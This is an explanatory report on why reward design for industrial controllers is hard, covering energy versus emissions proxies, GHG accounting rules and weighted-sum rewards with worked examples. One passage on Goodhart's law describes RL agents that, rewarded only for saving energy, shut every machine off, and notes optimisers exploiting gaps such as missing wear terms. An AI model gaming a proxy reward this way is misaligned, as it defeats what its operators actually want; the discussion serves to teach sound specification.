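# Why reward specification is hard in industrial optimisation: carbon emissions versus production output

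## The plant, the controller and the reward

Reward specification means expressing what an automatic controller should achieve as a single number that a computer can calculate. In a factory, that number has to cover at least output, which the owners want to raise, and carbon dioxide emissions, which the owners, their customers or their regulators want to lower. These goals conflict because making more parts usually takes more electricity or fuel. Industry accounts for almost 40% of global energy consumption, and machines use about half of the electricity in an average factory, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Control of Production Systems* (Loffredo, 2023), a doctoral dissertation from the Politecnico di Milano.

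### What a controller decides

Industrial controllers may switch machines on and off, set temperatures, or schedule jobs on machines in advance, moving heavy loads to hours when electricity is cheap. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Two units burn gas to make heat and electricity together, a boiler makes heat alone, and a tank stores heat for later. The controller chooses whether each device runs and at what setting, while simpler local controllers below it operate the pumps and valves. The network has to deliver water at 70 °C during production and at 55 °C when it heats only the building.

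Most plants use fixed rules for control. A hysteresis rule switches a boiler on when the water falls below one temperature and off when it rises above a higher one, and the gap between the two stops the boiler from switching on and off too often. For settings that vary continuously, such as the opening of a valve, engineers use a PID controller, which makes corrections based on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The simplest rule is to leave everything running, and *Reinforcement learning for energy-efficient control of multi-stage production lines* (Loffredo, May and Matta, 2023) reports that this is still common practice. Fixed rules are robust, and a technician can read them. They also don't require a written objective, because the engineer who picks the thresholds sets the balance between energy and output without stating it. However, according to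 Lademann and colleagues, it is difficult to find the best action with such rules when the plant is complex and its goals conflict.

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the thresholds with a model of the plant and an explicit objective. At every step, a computer predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions, picks the sequence with the best score, carries out only its first action, then measures the plant again and repeats the process. In Darmstadt, an MPC planner with a forecast of electricity prices could run the gas units when power is expensive and store the heat for later. How well MPC works depends on the model. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the chemical and biological industries, explains that a model built from physics takes a lot of labour but may hold in untried conditions, while a model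 fitted to data is quick to build but may fail just outside that data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no hand-built plan of this kind. A program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to higher numbers. It can learn with no prior knowledge of how the plant behaves, although engineers nearly always let it practise on a simulator first, because trial and error on real equipment is expensive. Few factories use it yet. In 2024 Lawrence and colleagues listed it among methods with "some niche applications", and in 2026 Lademann and colleagues still found that most studies of industrial energy systems had been run only in simulation. In their own plant, however, a learned controller issues commands every three minutes, and the old rules take over whenever the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves its permitted range, which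 is 45 to 85 °C during production.

MPC and RL both need someone to write the objective down.

### A workstation with six machines

Much of the evidence on energy and output comes from a computer model of a single workstation. The real workstation is part of a 20-operation line that makes cylinder heads for cars, and the line's owner supplied the figures. Loffredo used the model to train RL controllers. Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2024) later used it in *Active Inference Meeting Energy-Efficient Control of Parallel and Identical Machines* to test active inference, which starts from preferred outcomes instead of rewards.

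Parts arrive at random and wait in a buffer with room for ten. Six identical machines take them in order of arrival, and finished parts leave immediately. A machine draws 15 kW while busy, 9.3 kW while idle (switched on with nothing to work on), 10 kW while starting up, and almost nothing on standby or after a failure.

| Event | Mean time | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| A part arrives | 20 s | 0.050 |
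| A machine finishes a part | 83.7 s | 0.012 |
| A machine completes its start-up | 30 s | 0.033 |
| A working machine fails | 3,600 s | 0.001 (as printed) |
| A failed machine is working again | 30 s | 0.033 |

Each rate is one divided by a mean time, and the times in Loffredo's text show that the rates are per second. The text gives a mean of 3,600 seconds between failures, which are short stops for an hourly set-up procedure. That implies a failure rate of about 0.00028, but the dissertation's table lists 0.001, as does *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025). The error probably matters little, because with half-minute repairs a machine loses under 1% of its working time at the lower rate and about 3% at the higher one.

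These figures also show roughly how much energy could be saved. Six machines together can finish a part every 14 seconds, but a part arrives only every 20 seconds, so on average 4.2 machines are busy and 1.8 are idle. If all six stay on, idling uses about 17 kW of the roughly 80 kW total, or about a fifth of the electricity.

Nobody can recover all of that fifth because, as Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues point out, every switch takes time and energy. A start-up at 10 kW for 30 seconds uses 300 kJ, as much as an idle machine uses in 32 seconds. Switching off therefore saves energy only in gaps longer than that and wastes it in shorter ones, but arrivals are random, so the length of the gap is unknown when the decision is made. Switching off can also reduce output. One or two more parts arrive on average while a machine starts up, and if all six machines were off, an empty buffer would fill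 in a little over three minutes. Once the buffer is full, arrivals stop, and the workstation permanently loses the parts that would have come in.

Loffredo compared several ways of balancing energy use against output, measuring each against a workstation that is always on. A fixed rule that switches a machine off as soon as it finishes a part, and on again when the next part arrives, saved 5.72% of the energy and lost 3.34% of the output. The RL policy that Loffredo preferred saved 7.72% of the energy and lost 1.20% of the output. Because every random time in this model follows a simple known distribution, the best policy could also be calculated exactly. With the loss of output held to 1.15%, no policy can save more than 8.86% of the energy, which is less than half of what goes into idling. Real plants seldom allow such a calculation, which is the main reason for trying RL on them.

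All of these percentages refer to energy. The model contains no carbon dioxide, and a kilowatt-hour saved merely stands in for emissions avoided.

### State, action, policy, reward

In RL, the *state* is the information available when a decision is made. For Loffredo's controller, this is how full the buffer is and whether each machine is working. The *action* is the number of machines that should be working, from zero to six, but the controller may not interrupt a machine that is processing a part or starting up. The controller chooses an action whenever something in the workstation changes, rather than at fixed intervals.

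A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. It can be very simple. When Loffredo solved an exact model of the workstation for low energy use, with a small penalty for parts left waiting, the resulting policy was to keep one machine on for each part in the buffer, up to all six machines. This saved 9.38% of the energy but kept too few machines available to meet the target Loffredo had set for the workstation. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network represents the policy instead.

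The *reward* is the number that the controller receives after each step. A good action now may pay off only later, so RL does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the average value of the *discounted return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between zero and one that shrinks each reward more the later it comes. With γ at 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps after the next one counts for 37% of its undiscounted value. Discounting keeps the sum finite even though a factory has no last step. Lademann and colleagues see advantages in maximising the average reward per step instead, but they describe that approach as largely unexplored.

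Nothing in this setup checks whether the reward is sensible, so a learning algorithm will optimise the wrong reward just as efficiently as the right one.

### True objective and proxy

The *true objective* is what the people responsible for the plant want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the car-parts line, it presumably includes on-time delivery of cylinder heads that customers accept, machines that last for years, and less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. No sensor measures all of this as a single figure, so engineers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. In the workstation model, the proxies are the number of finished parts and the energy used.

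Both are reasonable, but both leave things out. The company sells what comes off the end of the line, while the controller's reward covers a single workstation, and Loffredo warns that actions that are optimal there may not benefit the rest of the line. Energy is also an imperfect proxy for carbon emissions. In a three-day test on the Darmstadt heating network, Lademann and colleagues found that the learned controller was less energy-efficient than the fixed rules (72.4% against 74.7%) but had slightly lower emissions (275.8 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour against 279.6). The two runs began from different conditions and the difference in emissions is small, so this is weak evidence about which controller is cleaner, but it does show that efficiency and emissions scores can rank the same two controllers in opposite orders.

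Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because the proxy matched the true objective under the ways people had previously run the plant, while an optimiser also searches other ways of running it. In normal operation, low electricity use at the workstation is a fair sign that little is going to waste. But when Loffredo trained four kinds of RL agent with low energy use as the entire reward, all four switched every machine off, saving 100% of the energy and making no parts.

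Nobody would install that controller, and the obvious fix is to put output back into the reward. The specification can still fail in the measurement, the combination or the optimisation.

The measurement fails when the reward uses figures other than the ones that matter. An electricity meter records kilowatt-hours, but the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour depends on which power stations supplied the electricity. A parts counter may include parts that inspectors later scrap.

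Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how much energy a lost part is worth. Machining one part takes 15 kW for 83.7 seconds, or about 0.35 kWh, but this figure is not enough to determine how many kilowatt-hours saved would justify making one part fewer. That depends on prices, contracts and the harm that emissions do, none of which the workstation's instruments measure. Lademann and colleagues met the same difficulty in Darmstadt, where aims such as a reliable heat supply or low wear have no direct price, so the designer has to choose their relative weights.

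Optimisation can itself cause trouble, because a search for more reward will use any gap the designer left. Loffredo's reward has a term for output and a term for energy, but none for wear. It therefore penalises a restart only for the electricity used and the delay caused, and the controller can switch machines as often as doing so increases the reward. On real equipment, frequent switching could get expensive; the manufacturer of the gas units in Darmstadt specifies that they should run for at least three hours at a time on average. An engineer adjusting a timer by hand would probably never switch machines often enough for the missing term to matter, but an algorithm that tries thousands of policies may well do so if that increases the reward.

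## How emissions and output are measured

Factories rarely measure carbon dioxide directly. Some large chimneys carry gas analysers, but most emissions figures come from a multiplication:

emissions = energy used × emission factor

The *emission factor* is the number of kilograms of CO2 that accountants attribute to one unit of electricity or fuel. With all six machines on, the car-parts workstation uses about 80 kWh in an hour, so a factor of 0.4 kg per kWh gives 32 kg of CO2. Someone has to choose the factor, the boundary around the plant and the period to measure. Each choice loses some information, and a controller that receives only the final figure cannot respond to the information that was lost.

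### From the meter to a figure for CO2

An electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours accurately, but only those that pass through it. A meter on a single machine leaves out the electricity used by the compressor that supplies the machine with air, while a meter at the factory gate combines the machine's use with that of everything else in the factory. A monthly reading also does not show the hours in which the factory used the electricity.

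The emission factor for fuel burned on site is calculated from the fuel's carbon content. Natural gas contains a nearly constant share of carbon, and burning it completely releases about 0.2 kg of CO2 per kWh of energy in the gas. Methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than CO2, can escape from an engine unburned. The gas meter reading stays the same when this happens, so a controller may learn to increase emissions that no instrument records.

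Emissions from electricity are harder to measure because they happen at power stations that the factory doesn't own. Even the emissions factor for one fuel can vary a good deal. *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (Jiang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.60 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for natural gas. *LACE-S* (Cho, Ko and Zhu, 2026) uses 0.36 tonnes per MWh for an efficient combined-cycle gas plant, even though that figure also includes methane and nitrous oxide. A real grid mixes power from many stations, so whoever calculates the emissions must also choose which stations to count.

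The boundary determines whose emissions go into the total. Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of accounting standards that sorts emissions into three *scopes*. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, mainly by burning fuel. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of the supply chain, such as those from making the metal in a casting or transporting it by lorry.

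A boundary that leaves out one of these scopes can mislead a controller. In the Darmstadt heating network, for example, the boiler needs less gas for a given amount of heat than the units that also generate electricity. A reward that counted only Scope 1 would therefore favour the boiler, even when the factory would have to replace that electricity with coal power. Including Scope 3 would solve some of these problems, but its figures are the least consistent. Two companies in the same sector can report different totals for similar operations, according to Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026).

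GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the current rules require two figures for Scope 2. The *location-based* figure uses the average emissions of the grid where the factory operates. The *market-based* figure depends on which electricity the company has contracted to buy, so a factory on a coal-heavy grid can report zero if it buys enough renewable certificates.

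Time resolution matters most for the market-based figure. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 MWh a year, 400 of them at night, and buys certificates for 1,000 MWh of solar power. If it matches certificates to consumption over the whole year, its market-based emissions are zero. If it had to match them hour by hour, the certificates could cover at most the 600 MWh it uses during the day.

Energy saved is an unreliable proxy for carbon avoided. Loffredo's preferred policy saves about 6.1 kWh per hour at the workstation, which avoids 1.2 kg of CO2 per hour at an emission factor of 0.2 kg per kWh and 4.3 kg at a factor of 0.7. A market-based account that already stands at zero would show no reduction, so a controller rewarded on that account would have no incentive to save electricity.

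### Average and marginal factors

An *average* emission factor is a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies. A *marginal* factor is the change in emissions caused by using one more unit of electricity. They differ because power stations don't all respond when demand rises. Wind farms, solar parks and most nuclear plants already produce what they can, so the extra unit usually comes from a station that burns fuel.

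The figures below are invented, but they show how much can depend on the choice. A factory moves 1 MWh of work from hour A to hour B:

| | Average factor (kg/MWh) | Marginal factor (kg/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Hour A: the factory uses 1 MWh less | 400 | 400 |
| Hour B: the factory uses 1 MWh more | 200 | 700 |
| Effect of the move | 200 kg less | 300 kg more |

Hour B might be a windy night when a coal plant adjusts its output to meet changes in demand. If the factory uses hourly average factors, its reported emissions fall by 200 kg, while the grid's actual emissions rise by 300 kg. A company that applies one average factor to the whole year would report no change.

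Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when consumers react to the average factor. In their model, each consumer weighs the value of a megawatt-hour against its price plus a carbon charge, which is the grid's average factor multiplied by a cost per tonne. Generators, consumers and the owners of the power lines respond to one another until none of them can gain by changing only their own decisions, which economists call an equilibrium.

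The first test used a grid of three connection points, or buses, and a carbon cost of $20 per tonne. In one case the cheapest generator was the dirtiest, so the average emissions factor was high, at 0.913 tonnes per MWh. Consumers cut demand by 33%, from 48 to 32 MW, but emissions fell by only 21%, because the more expensive, cleaner generators reduced their output. (The paper gives starting emissions of 37 tonnes, but its generator data imply 37.6, which would make the fall 22%.) In the other case the cheapest generator was the cleanest, and the average factor was only 0.4. Consumers cut demand by less than 3%, yet emissions fell by 6.5%.

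Each megawatt-hour cut avoided about half a tonne of emissions in the first case and one tonne in the second. The average emissions factor therefore led consumers to cut more in the first case, where each cut avoided less. When Jiang and colleagues limited the capacity of one power line, consumers in the second case stopped cutting, although the generators that would have responded were still dirtier than those in the first.

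The same thing happened in their larger test, which used a standard model grid with 73 buses, 158 generators and 51 consumers who could each reduce demand by up to 20%. Carbon costs between $10 and $40 per tonne changed nothing. At $80 to $100, generation fell by 4.6% and emissions by 10.7%, which works out at 0.82 tonnes avoided per megawatt-hour. The average factor that consumers responded to started at about 0.35, so it understated the benefit by more than half.

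These consumers could only reduce their demand, despite the word "shifting" in the paper's title. In this simple model, a reduction can't raise emissions, however poor the signal is. Moving demand raises emissions when the increase in one place or hour exceeds the saving in another, as in the table above.

Cho and colleagues tested shifting demand and found that marginal factors can fail as well, because they hold only for small changes. In their example, a line that can carry 5 MW connects two buses. A cheap generator at the first bus emits one tonne per megawatt-hour, and an expensive one at the second emits nothing. With 5 MW of demand at each bus, the cheap generator supplies everything and emits 10 tonnes an hour. The marginal factor is one tonne per megawatt-hour at both buses, so by that measure moving demand between them would not change emissions. Moving 1 MW from the first bus to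 the second actually cuts emissions to 9 tonnes an hour, because the line is already full and the clean generator has to supply the extra megawatt.

The alternative, LACE-S, is a neural network that calculates an emissions factor for each location from the pattern of demand across the grid. It was trained on simulated demand patterns, 50,000 of them in the basic version, to meet two requirements. The factors multiplied by local demand should add up to the grid's total emissions, and a small change in demand at any location should change that total by the correct marginal amount. In the example, the factors are 1.013 at the first bus and 0.987 at the second, which correctly favours the move.

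The main test used a simulated grid with 30 buses, where six large consumers could each move up to 5 MW of demand as long as total demand stayed the same. The consumers minimised their emissions according to one signal, and a simulation of the electricity market then calculated what the generators actually emitted.

| Signal | Change in grid emissions |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of how the grid will respond | −0.13% |
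| LACE-S | −0.10% |
| Marginal factors averaged along a path of rising demand | +0.05% |
| Marginal factor at each location | +0.13% |
| Factors that trace power flows from generators to consumers | +0.13% |

Across 1,000 demand patterns, following LACE-S never raised emissions, while following each of the three existing signals did in many cases. The comparison excludes the grid's average emissions factor because it is the same everywhere and so cannot guide a choice between locations.

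This result does not justify returning to average factors. Cho and colleagues set demand at 110 to 130% of its normal level because at lower levels no line was congested and the marginal factor was the same everywhere, so they tested local marginal factors under the conditions where these are least stable. All the generators in the test burn fossil fuels, the differences are around a tenth of a percent, and LACE-S was trained on complete simulations that a factory operator would not have. A single factory on a large grid usually makes small changes, for which the marginal factor is the better guide. The result matters more for very large consumers, or for many factories that follow one signal at the same time.

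Marginal factors also have to be modelled, because they depend on what the power stations would have done otherwise and so cannot be metered. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (Bernhard and Yardimci, 2026) describes a system that used estimates from the non-profit WattTime to move computing work between data centres. The system acted on a forecast and calculated its emissions afterwards from historical estimates, which WattTime may itself revise. Bernhard and Yardimci work for a company that operates such a system, but one of their findings is simple arithmetic. WattTime also publishes a score from 0 to 100 that compares a region's marginal factor with that region's own range. At one point the factor was about 568 kg per MWh in Dallas and 603 in Atlanta, yet Dallas had the worse score because its factor is often much lower. A manufacturer with plants in both cities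 could use the score to decide when to run a process, but would go wrong if it used the score to choose between the plants.

### The dispute over the rules

*Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard* (Worland, 2026) describes the underlying question as who is responsible for each ton of emissions. Average factors suit that question because the shares they assign add up to the total. Shares based on marginal factors generally don't; after the move in the two-bus example, they would attribute only 4 of the 9 tonnes to consumers. A controller choosing when to run a furnace needs a measure of how its choice changes emissions, which a fair share of the grid's total doesn't provide. Accountants call dividing up the total *attributional* accounting and measuring the effects of a choice *consequential* accounting.

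The GHG Protocol asked for views on a consequential method that multiplies electricity by marginal emission rates. Its *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarises the 185 responses. Supporters of consequential accounting said that it directs money to where it cuts emissions most, and that it can account for the value of batteries and flexible demand, which appear only as extra consumption in an attributional account. Critics said that the data is costly, that different methods give very different results, and that it is hard to audit a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Several parties might also claim the same avoided emissions.

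Of the 133 respondents who gave a view on the proposed formula, 84 rejected it, though not always because it used marginal factors. Some objected that it counted only the emissions a project avoids, and wanted it to subtract those that a company's electricity use causes.

Even people who favour marginal factors disagree over which one to use. The *operating margin* describes how existing power stations respond to a change in demand, and the *build margin* describes which stations companies will later build or close because of it. The operating margin is enough to assess starting a furnace an hour later tonight. The build margin also matters if a controller will shift demand every night for ten years, but it depends on forecasts of fuel prices and policy.

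A plant could reward its controller based on marginal emissions and still publish average emissions, but the two may move in opposite directions. If the factory in the earlier table instead moved its megawatt-hour from hour B to hour A, the grid would emit 300 kg less and the company would report 200 kg more. Managers whose bonuses depend on the published figure may not keep such a controller for long.

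The GHG Protocol has been revising its electricity rules since 2022, and the outcome is still open. Its proposal kept both the location-based and the market-based figure, but would require large companies to match their clean-power certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. Supporters hoped that stricter matching would make the claims more credible, because companies already exploit gaps in carbon rules. Nearly 1,100 responses arrived by the end of January 2026. Only 22% of respondents, and only 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*.

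Opponents argued that strict matching would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters replied that loose matching does little to get new clean plants built. The minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) record that, in an informal poll on July 14, 2026, a large majority of the organisation's standards board backed, in principle, developing two separate market-based measures, one for each view. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both, and a working group was due to take up the details in September. Consequential accounting has moved to a separate project on companies' wider climate actions. An open letter published by Clean Air Task Force (2026) in June supports this kind of separation, on the grounds that other claims should never make the basic emissions account less accurate.

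The GHG Protocol now plans to merge its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization, and Morrison (2026) reports that a public consultation should follow in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, the existing guidance, published in 2015, remains in place. Some companies will have to look at hourly data sooner. In *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, Wright (2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has left hourly matching optional for now, but its new rules will make major electricity users disclose how closely they match.

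### Total emissions and emissions intensity

*Emissions intensity* is emissions divided by output. It is a popular measure because it lets a company compare a busy year with a quiet one, but it can improve while emissions rise. In this invented example, a plant cleans up its process and grows:

| | Product | CO2 per tonne of product | Total CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 t | 2.0 t | 200 t |
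| After | 130 t | 1.8 t | 234 t |
| Change | +30% | −10% | +17% |

If intensity falls by 10%, total emissions rise whenever output grows by more than about 11%. The increase may still be good for the climate. If the plant's extra 30 tonnes of output replaced product from a competitor that emits 2.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, the competitor's emissions would fall by 75 tonnes while the plant's own rose by 34. But the plant's instruments can't show whether the competitor produced any less.

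Intensity can also get worse when emissions fall. Based on the power figures for the car-parts workstation, and assuming no breakdowns, six machines that are always on use about 0.44 kWh per part when a part arrives every 20 seconds. If parts arrived half as often, the machines would idle more, and each part would take about 0.75 kWh. Energy per part would rise by 70%, even though total energy use would fall by 15%.

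Energy use per part is useful for judging a controller. The fixed rule that switches a machine off after each part cut total energy use by 5.72% but energy use per part by only about 2.5%, because more than half of the apparent saving came from making fewer parts. Loffredo's preferred RL policy still cut energy use per part by about 6.6%. If the factory had to make up the lost parts later, the per-part figures would be closer to its actual saving.

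### What counts as output

Output seems easier to measure than emissions, because a sensor can count parts. But customers pay for parts that work and arrive when they need them. Suppose that a line uses 450 kWh to make 1,000 parts, that 950 of them pass inspection, and that 900 reach the customer on time:

| Definition of output | Parts | Energy per part |
|---|---|---|
| Parts made | 1,000 | 0.45 kWh |
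| Good parts | 950 | 0.47 kWh |
| Good parts delivered on time | 900 | 0.50 kWh |

Measures of output that are closer to what the company wants are less closely tied to the controller's actions. A controller rewarded for every part made receives full credit for scrap. If it can save energy by shortening a warm-up that the machine needs for accuracy, it will, and the factory will then need more metal and machine time to replace the rejects. Counting only good parts prevents this, but the inspection may come hours later. Counting deliveries is closer still to what the company wants, but the controller has less influence over them, since a part can arrive late because a lorry was delayed.

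Few experiments change only the definition and keep the rest of the reward the same. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, attempted this for buildings, where occupants' comfort takes the place of output. They simulated five homes in CityLearn, each with a battery and an air conditioner. One RL controller managed all five, and its reward was a weighted sum of an energy term (0.60), a comfort term (0.20) and a term for demand on the grid (0.20).

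One version measured comfort by how far the temperature strayed from a permitted band. The other used the Predicted Mean Vote, an international standard that uses air temperature, radiant heat, air speed, humidity, activity and clothing to estimate how warm or cold people feel on a scale from −3 to 3. Both versions had the same weights, learning method and length of training. Each ran five times with different random starting points. The table shows the average results relative to those of CityLearn's fixed rules, which count as 1. Lower is better throughout.

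| | Comfort as a temperature band | Comfort as Predicted Mean Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 1.032 | 1.081 |
| Carbon emissions | 1.092 | 1.134 |
| Cost | 1.112 | 1.150 |
| Abrupt changes in demand | 1.548 | 1.775 |
| Daily peak demand | 0.963 | 1.063 |

Predicted Mean Vote, the more scientific definition, did worse than the temperature band on all five measures. Zaregarizi and Yavari describe the differences in cost and carbon as within one standard deviation, but both are slightly larger than that. The differences in peak demand and abrupt changes are clearer. Compared with the fixed rules, the controller reduced the daily peak by about 4% when it used the temperature band and raised it by about 6% when it used Predicted Mean Vote. Energy use was again a poor proxy for carbon. The temperature-band controller used 3% more electricity than the fixed rules but caused 9% more emissions,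 so it must have drawn a larger share of its power when electricity was more carbon-intensive.

The simulator did not supply indoor temperatures, so in both versions Zaregarizi and Yavari used the *outdoor* temperature, which no controller can change. If the remaining inputs were also fixed or came from the weather, as the paper's description suggests, then the comfort score was the same whatever the controller did and added the same amount to every policy's total reward. With enough training, both versions should then have arrived at the same behaviour. The results therefore do not show that a better definition of comfort leads to worse control.

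The training was short, at 50,000 hourly steps, or a little under six simulated years. A third controller, rewarded only for using less electricity, used 20% more than the fixed rules, which suggests that it was far from learning its task. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two comfort scores is that they disturbed an unfinished learning process in different ways. Before training a controller on any measure of output, engineers can run the simulator twice with very different actions to check whether the measure changes.

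## Combining output and emissions in one number

Once a factory has one figure for output and another for emissions, someone has to turn them into a single reward. Most designers use a weighted sum. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues write it like this for the car-parts workstation:

R = φ × (output ÷ maximum output) + (1 − φ) × (1 − energy ÷ maximum energy)

The weight φ (phi) ranges from 0, where only energy counts, to 1, where only output counts. Dividing output and energy by their maximums turns parts and kilowatts into fractions that the formula can add. Maximum output is what the workstation makes when all its machines stay on, and maximum energy is the 90 kW that six busy machines would draw.

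The formula uses energy rather than emissions. This makes no difference if the emission factor is constant, because the factor would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel out. If the factor changes from hour to hour, the designer has to use emissions instead.

### One weight and six machines

Keeping all six machines on maximises output, so the output term equals φ. With breakdowns at the printed rate, the machines draw about 78 kW on average, rather than the 80 kW estimated earlier. The energy bracket is then 1 − 78/90, or about 0.13, and the total score is φ + 0.13(1 − φ).

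A workstation with every machine off makes no parts and uses no energy, so it scores 1 − φ. This equals the score for leaving every machine on when φ is about 0.46. Below that value, shutting down scores higher. A φ of 0.5, which a designer might choose to treat both goals equally, is only slightly above this threshold.

More useful policies fall between these extremes. One of the RL policies trained for this workstation loses 1.27% of the output and saves 7.00% of the energy. Compared with leaving everything on, the lost output lowers its score by 0.0127φ, and the saved energy raises it by 0.07 × 78/90 × (1 − φ), or about 0.061(1 − φ). The policy therefore scores higher than leaving everything on only if φ is below about 0.83.

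These results assume that a workstation with all machines on processes all 180 parts that arrive each hour. In fact, it turns away parts that arrive when the buffer is full, but these are well under 1% of arrivals. Using 80 kW instead of 78 kW would move the lower threshold to 0.47 and leave the upper one at 0.83.

### A weight means nothing without its scaling

The formula implies an exchange rate between parts and electricity. Making one part fewer per hour lowers the reward by φ/180, and using one kilowatt-hour less per hour raises it by (1 − φ)/90. One part is therefore worth φ/[2(1 − φ)] kilowatt-hours, or 2.4 kWh at φ = 0.83.

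The 90 in this calculation was the designer's choice. Another designer might divide energy by 17 kW, the power that idling wastes when everything is on, because no controller could save much more than that without making fewer parts. The same weights would then imply very different exchange rates:

| φ | Worth of one part, dividing energy by 90 kW | Worth of one part, dividing energy by 17 kW |
|---|---|---|
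| 0.50 | 0.5 kWh | 0.1 kWh |
| 0.83 | 2.4 kWh | 0.5 kWh |
| 0.93 | 6.6 kWh | 1.3 kWh |
| 0.97 | 16 kWh | 3.1 kWh |
| 0.99 | 50 kWh | 9.4 kWh |

With the 17 kW scaling and φ = 0.83, a part is worth barely more than the 0.43 kWh the workstation uses to make it, so the controller would be close to shutting the workstation down. To value a part at the original 2.4 kWh, the designer would have to raise φ to about 0.96. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), which compares controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), likewise states that the weight in its own weighted sum determines the preference by itself only if the scaling factors are precise.

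Published weights are hard to interpret for this reason. Loffredo and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) at seven values of φ. A DQN is an RL method in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues list the losses and savings below. The last column is calculated from these figures, using the 78 kW and 180 parts an hour given above.

| φ in training | Output lost | Energy saved | Energy saved per lost part |
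|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 4.82% | 10.87% | 1.0 kWh |
| 0.94 | 3.34% | 9.92% | 1.3 kWh |
| 0.95 | 1.27% | 7.00% | 2.4 kWh |
| 0.96 | 1.27% | 7.62% | 2.6 kWh |
| 0.97 | 1.20% | 7.72% | 2.8 kWh |
| 0.98 | 0.54% | 2.72% | 2.2 kWh |
| 0.99 | 0.40% | 2.46% | 2.7 kWh |

A higher weight on output broadly reduces both the loss and the energy saving, as it should, but the steps are very uneven. The saving falls by five percentage points between 0.97 and 0.98 but hardly changes between 0.98 and 0.99. Between 0.95 and 0.97 it even rises, despite the lower weight on energy. Some of the unevenness arises because the trade-off in a weighted sum depends on the ratio φ ÷ (1 − φ), which grows by 18% between 0.93 and 0.94 but doubles between 0.98 and 0.99. The ratio can't explain why the saving rises between 0.95 and 0.97, which probably reflects luck in training.

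Under the simple formula, none of these seven policies would beat an always-on workstation at the φ used to train it. At φ = 0.97, leaving everything on scores 0.974 and the trained policy scores 0.964. The policies make sense only because Loffredo and colleagues scaled the terms differently. According to Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues, the output term was the average production rate since the start of the run, the energy term was the change from one step to the next, and both then went through an exponential function. A lost part affects that average less as the run gets longer, so φ may not have represented a fixed exchange rate.

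The last column of the table is more informative than φ because it has a unit and shows when further savings stop being worthwhile. The policy trained at 0.93 saves about 2.5 kWh more per hour than the one trained at 0.97, but makes 6.5 fewer parts. That is 0.38 kWh for each additional part lost, and machining a part takes 0.35 kWh, so nearly all of the additional saving comes from making fewer parts rather than idling less.

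### Turning the trade-off into money

The policy that loses 1.27% of the output saves about 5.5 kWh an hour and makes 2.3 fewer parts, hence the 2.4 kWh per lost part. Whether the trade is worth making depends on prices, and the ones used here are invented:

- electricity costs €0.15 per kWh
- each kilowatt-hour causes 0.4 kg of CO2
- each lost part costs the company €5 in profit

Giving up one part then saves €0.36 of electricity and 0.96 kg of CO2. The company is still €4.64 short, so avoiding 0.96 kg would have to be worth €4.64, which means a carbon price of about €4,800 per tonne. In general:

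carbon price needed = (profit per part − 2.4 × electricity price) ÷ (2.4 × emission factor)

| Profit lost with each part | Carbon price at which the trade pays |
|---|---|
| €0.30 | none needed |
| €0.50 | about €150 per tonne |
| €1.00 | about €670 per tonne |
| €5.00 | about €4,800 per tonne |

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues tried carbon costs from $10 to $100 per tonne in their grid model. No price in that range would justify this policy if a lost part is worth €5, while at 30 cents the policy is justified without any carbon price. The value of a lost part matters far more than the carbon price and is harder to determine. A lost part costs little if the workstation can make it up during a quiet period, or if a slower operation further down the line limits production anyway. It may cost much more than its profit if a customer's assembly line has to stop and wait for it.

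Once the company has set prices, it can calculate φ instead of guessing it. A part should be worth as many kilowatt-hours as its profit would buy at the combined price of electricity and carbon. With no carbon price, a part's €5 profit buys 33 kWh, so φ should be 0.985 in the original formula. A carbon price of €100 per tonne adds 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour, so €5 buys only 26 kWh and φ falls to 0.981. At €1,000 per tonne, φ falls only to 0.948.

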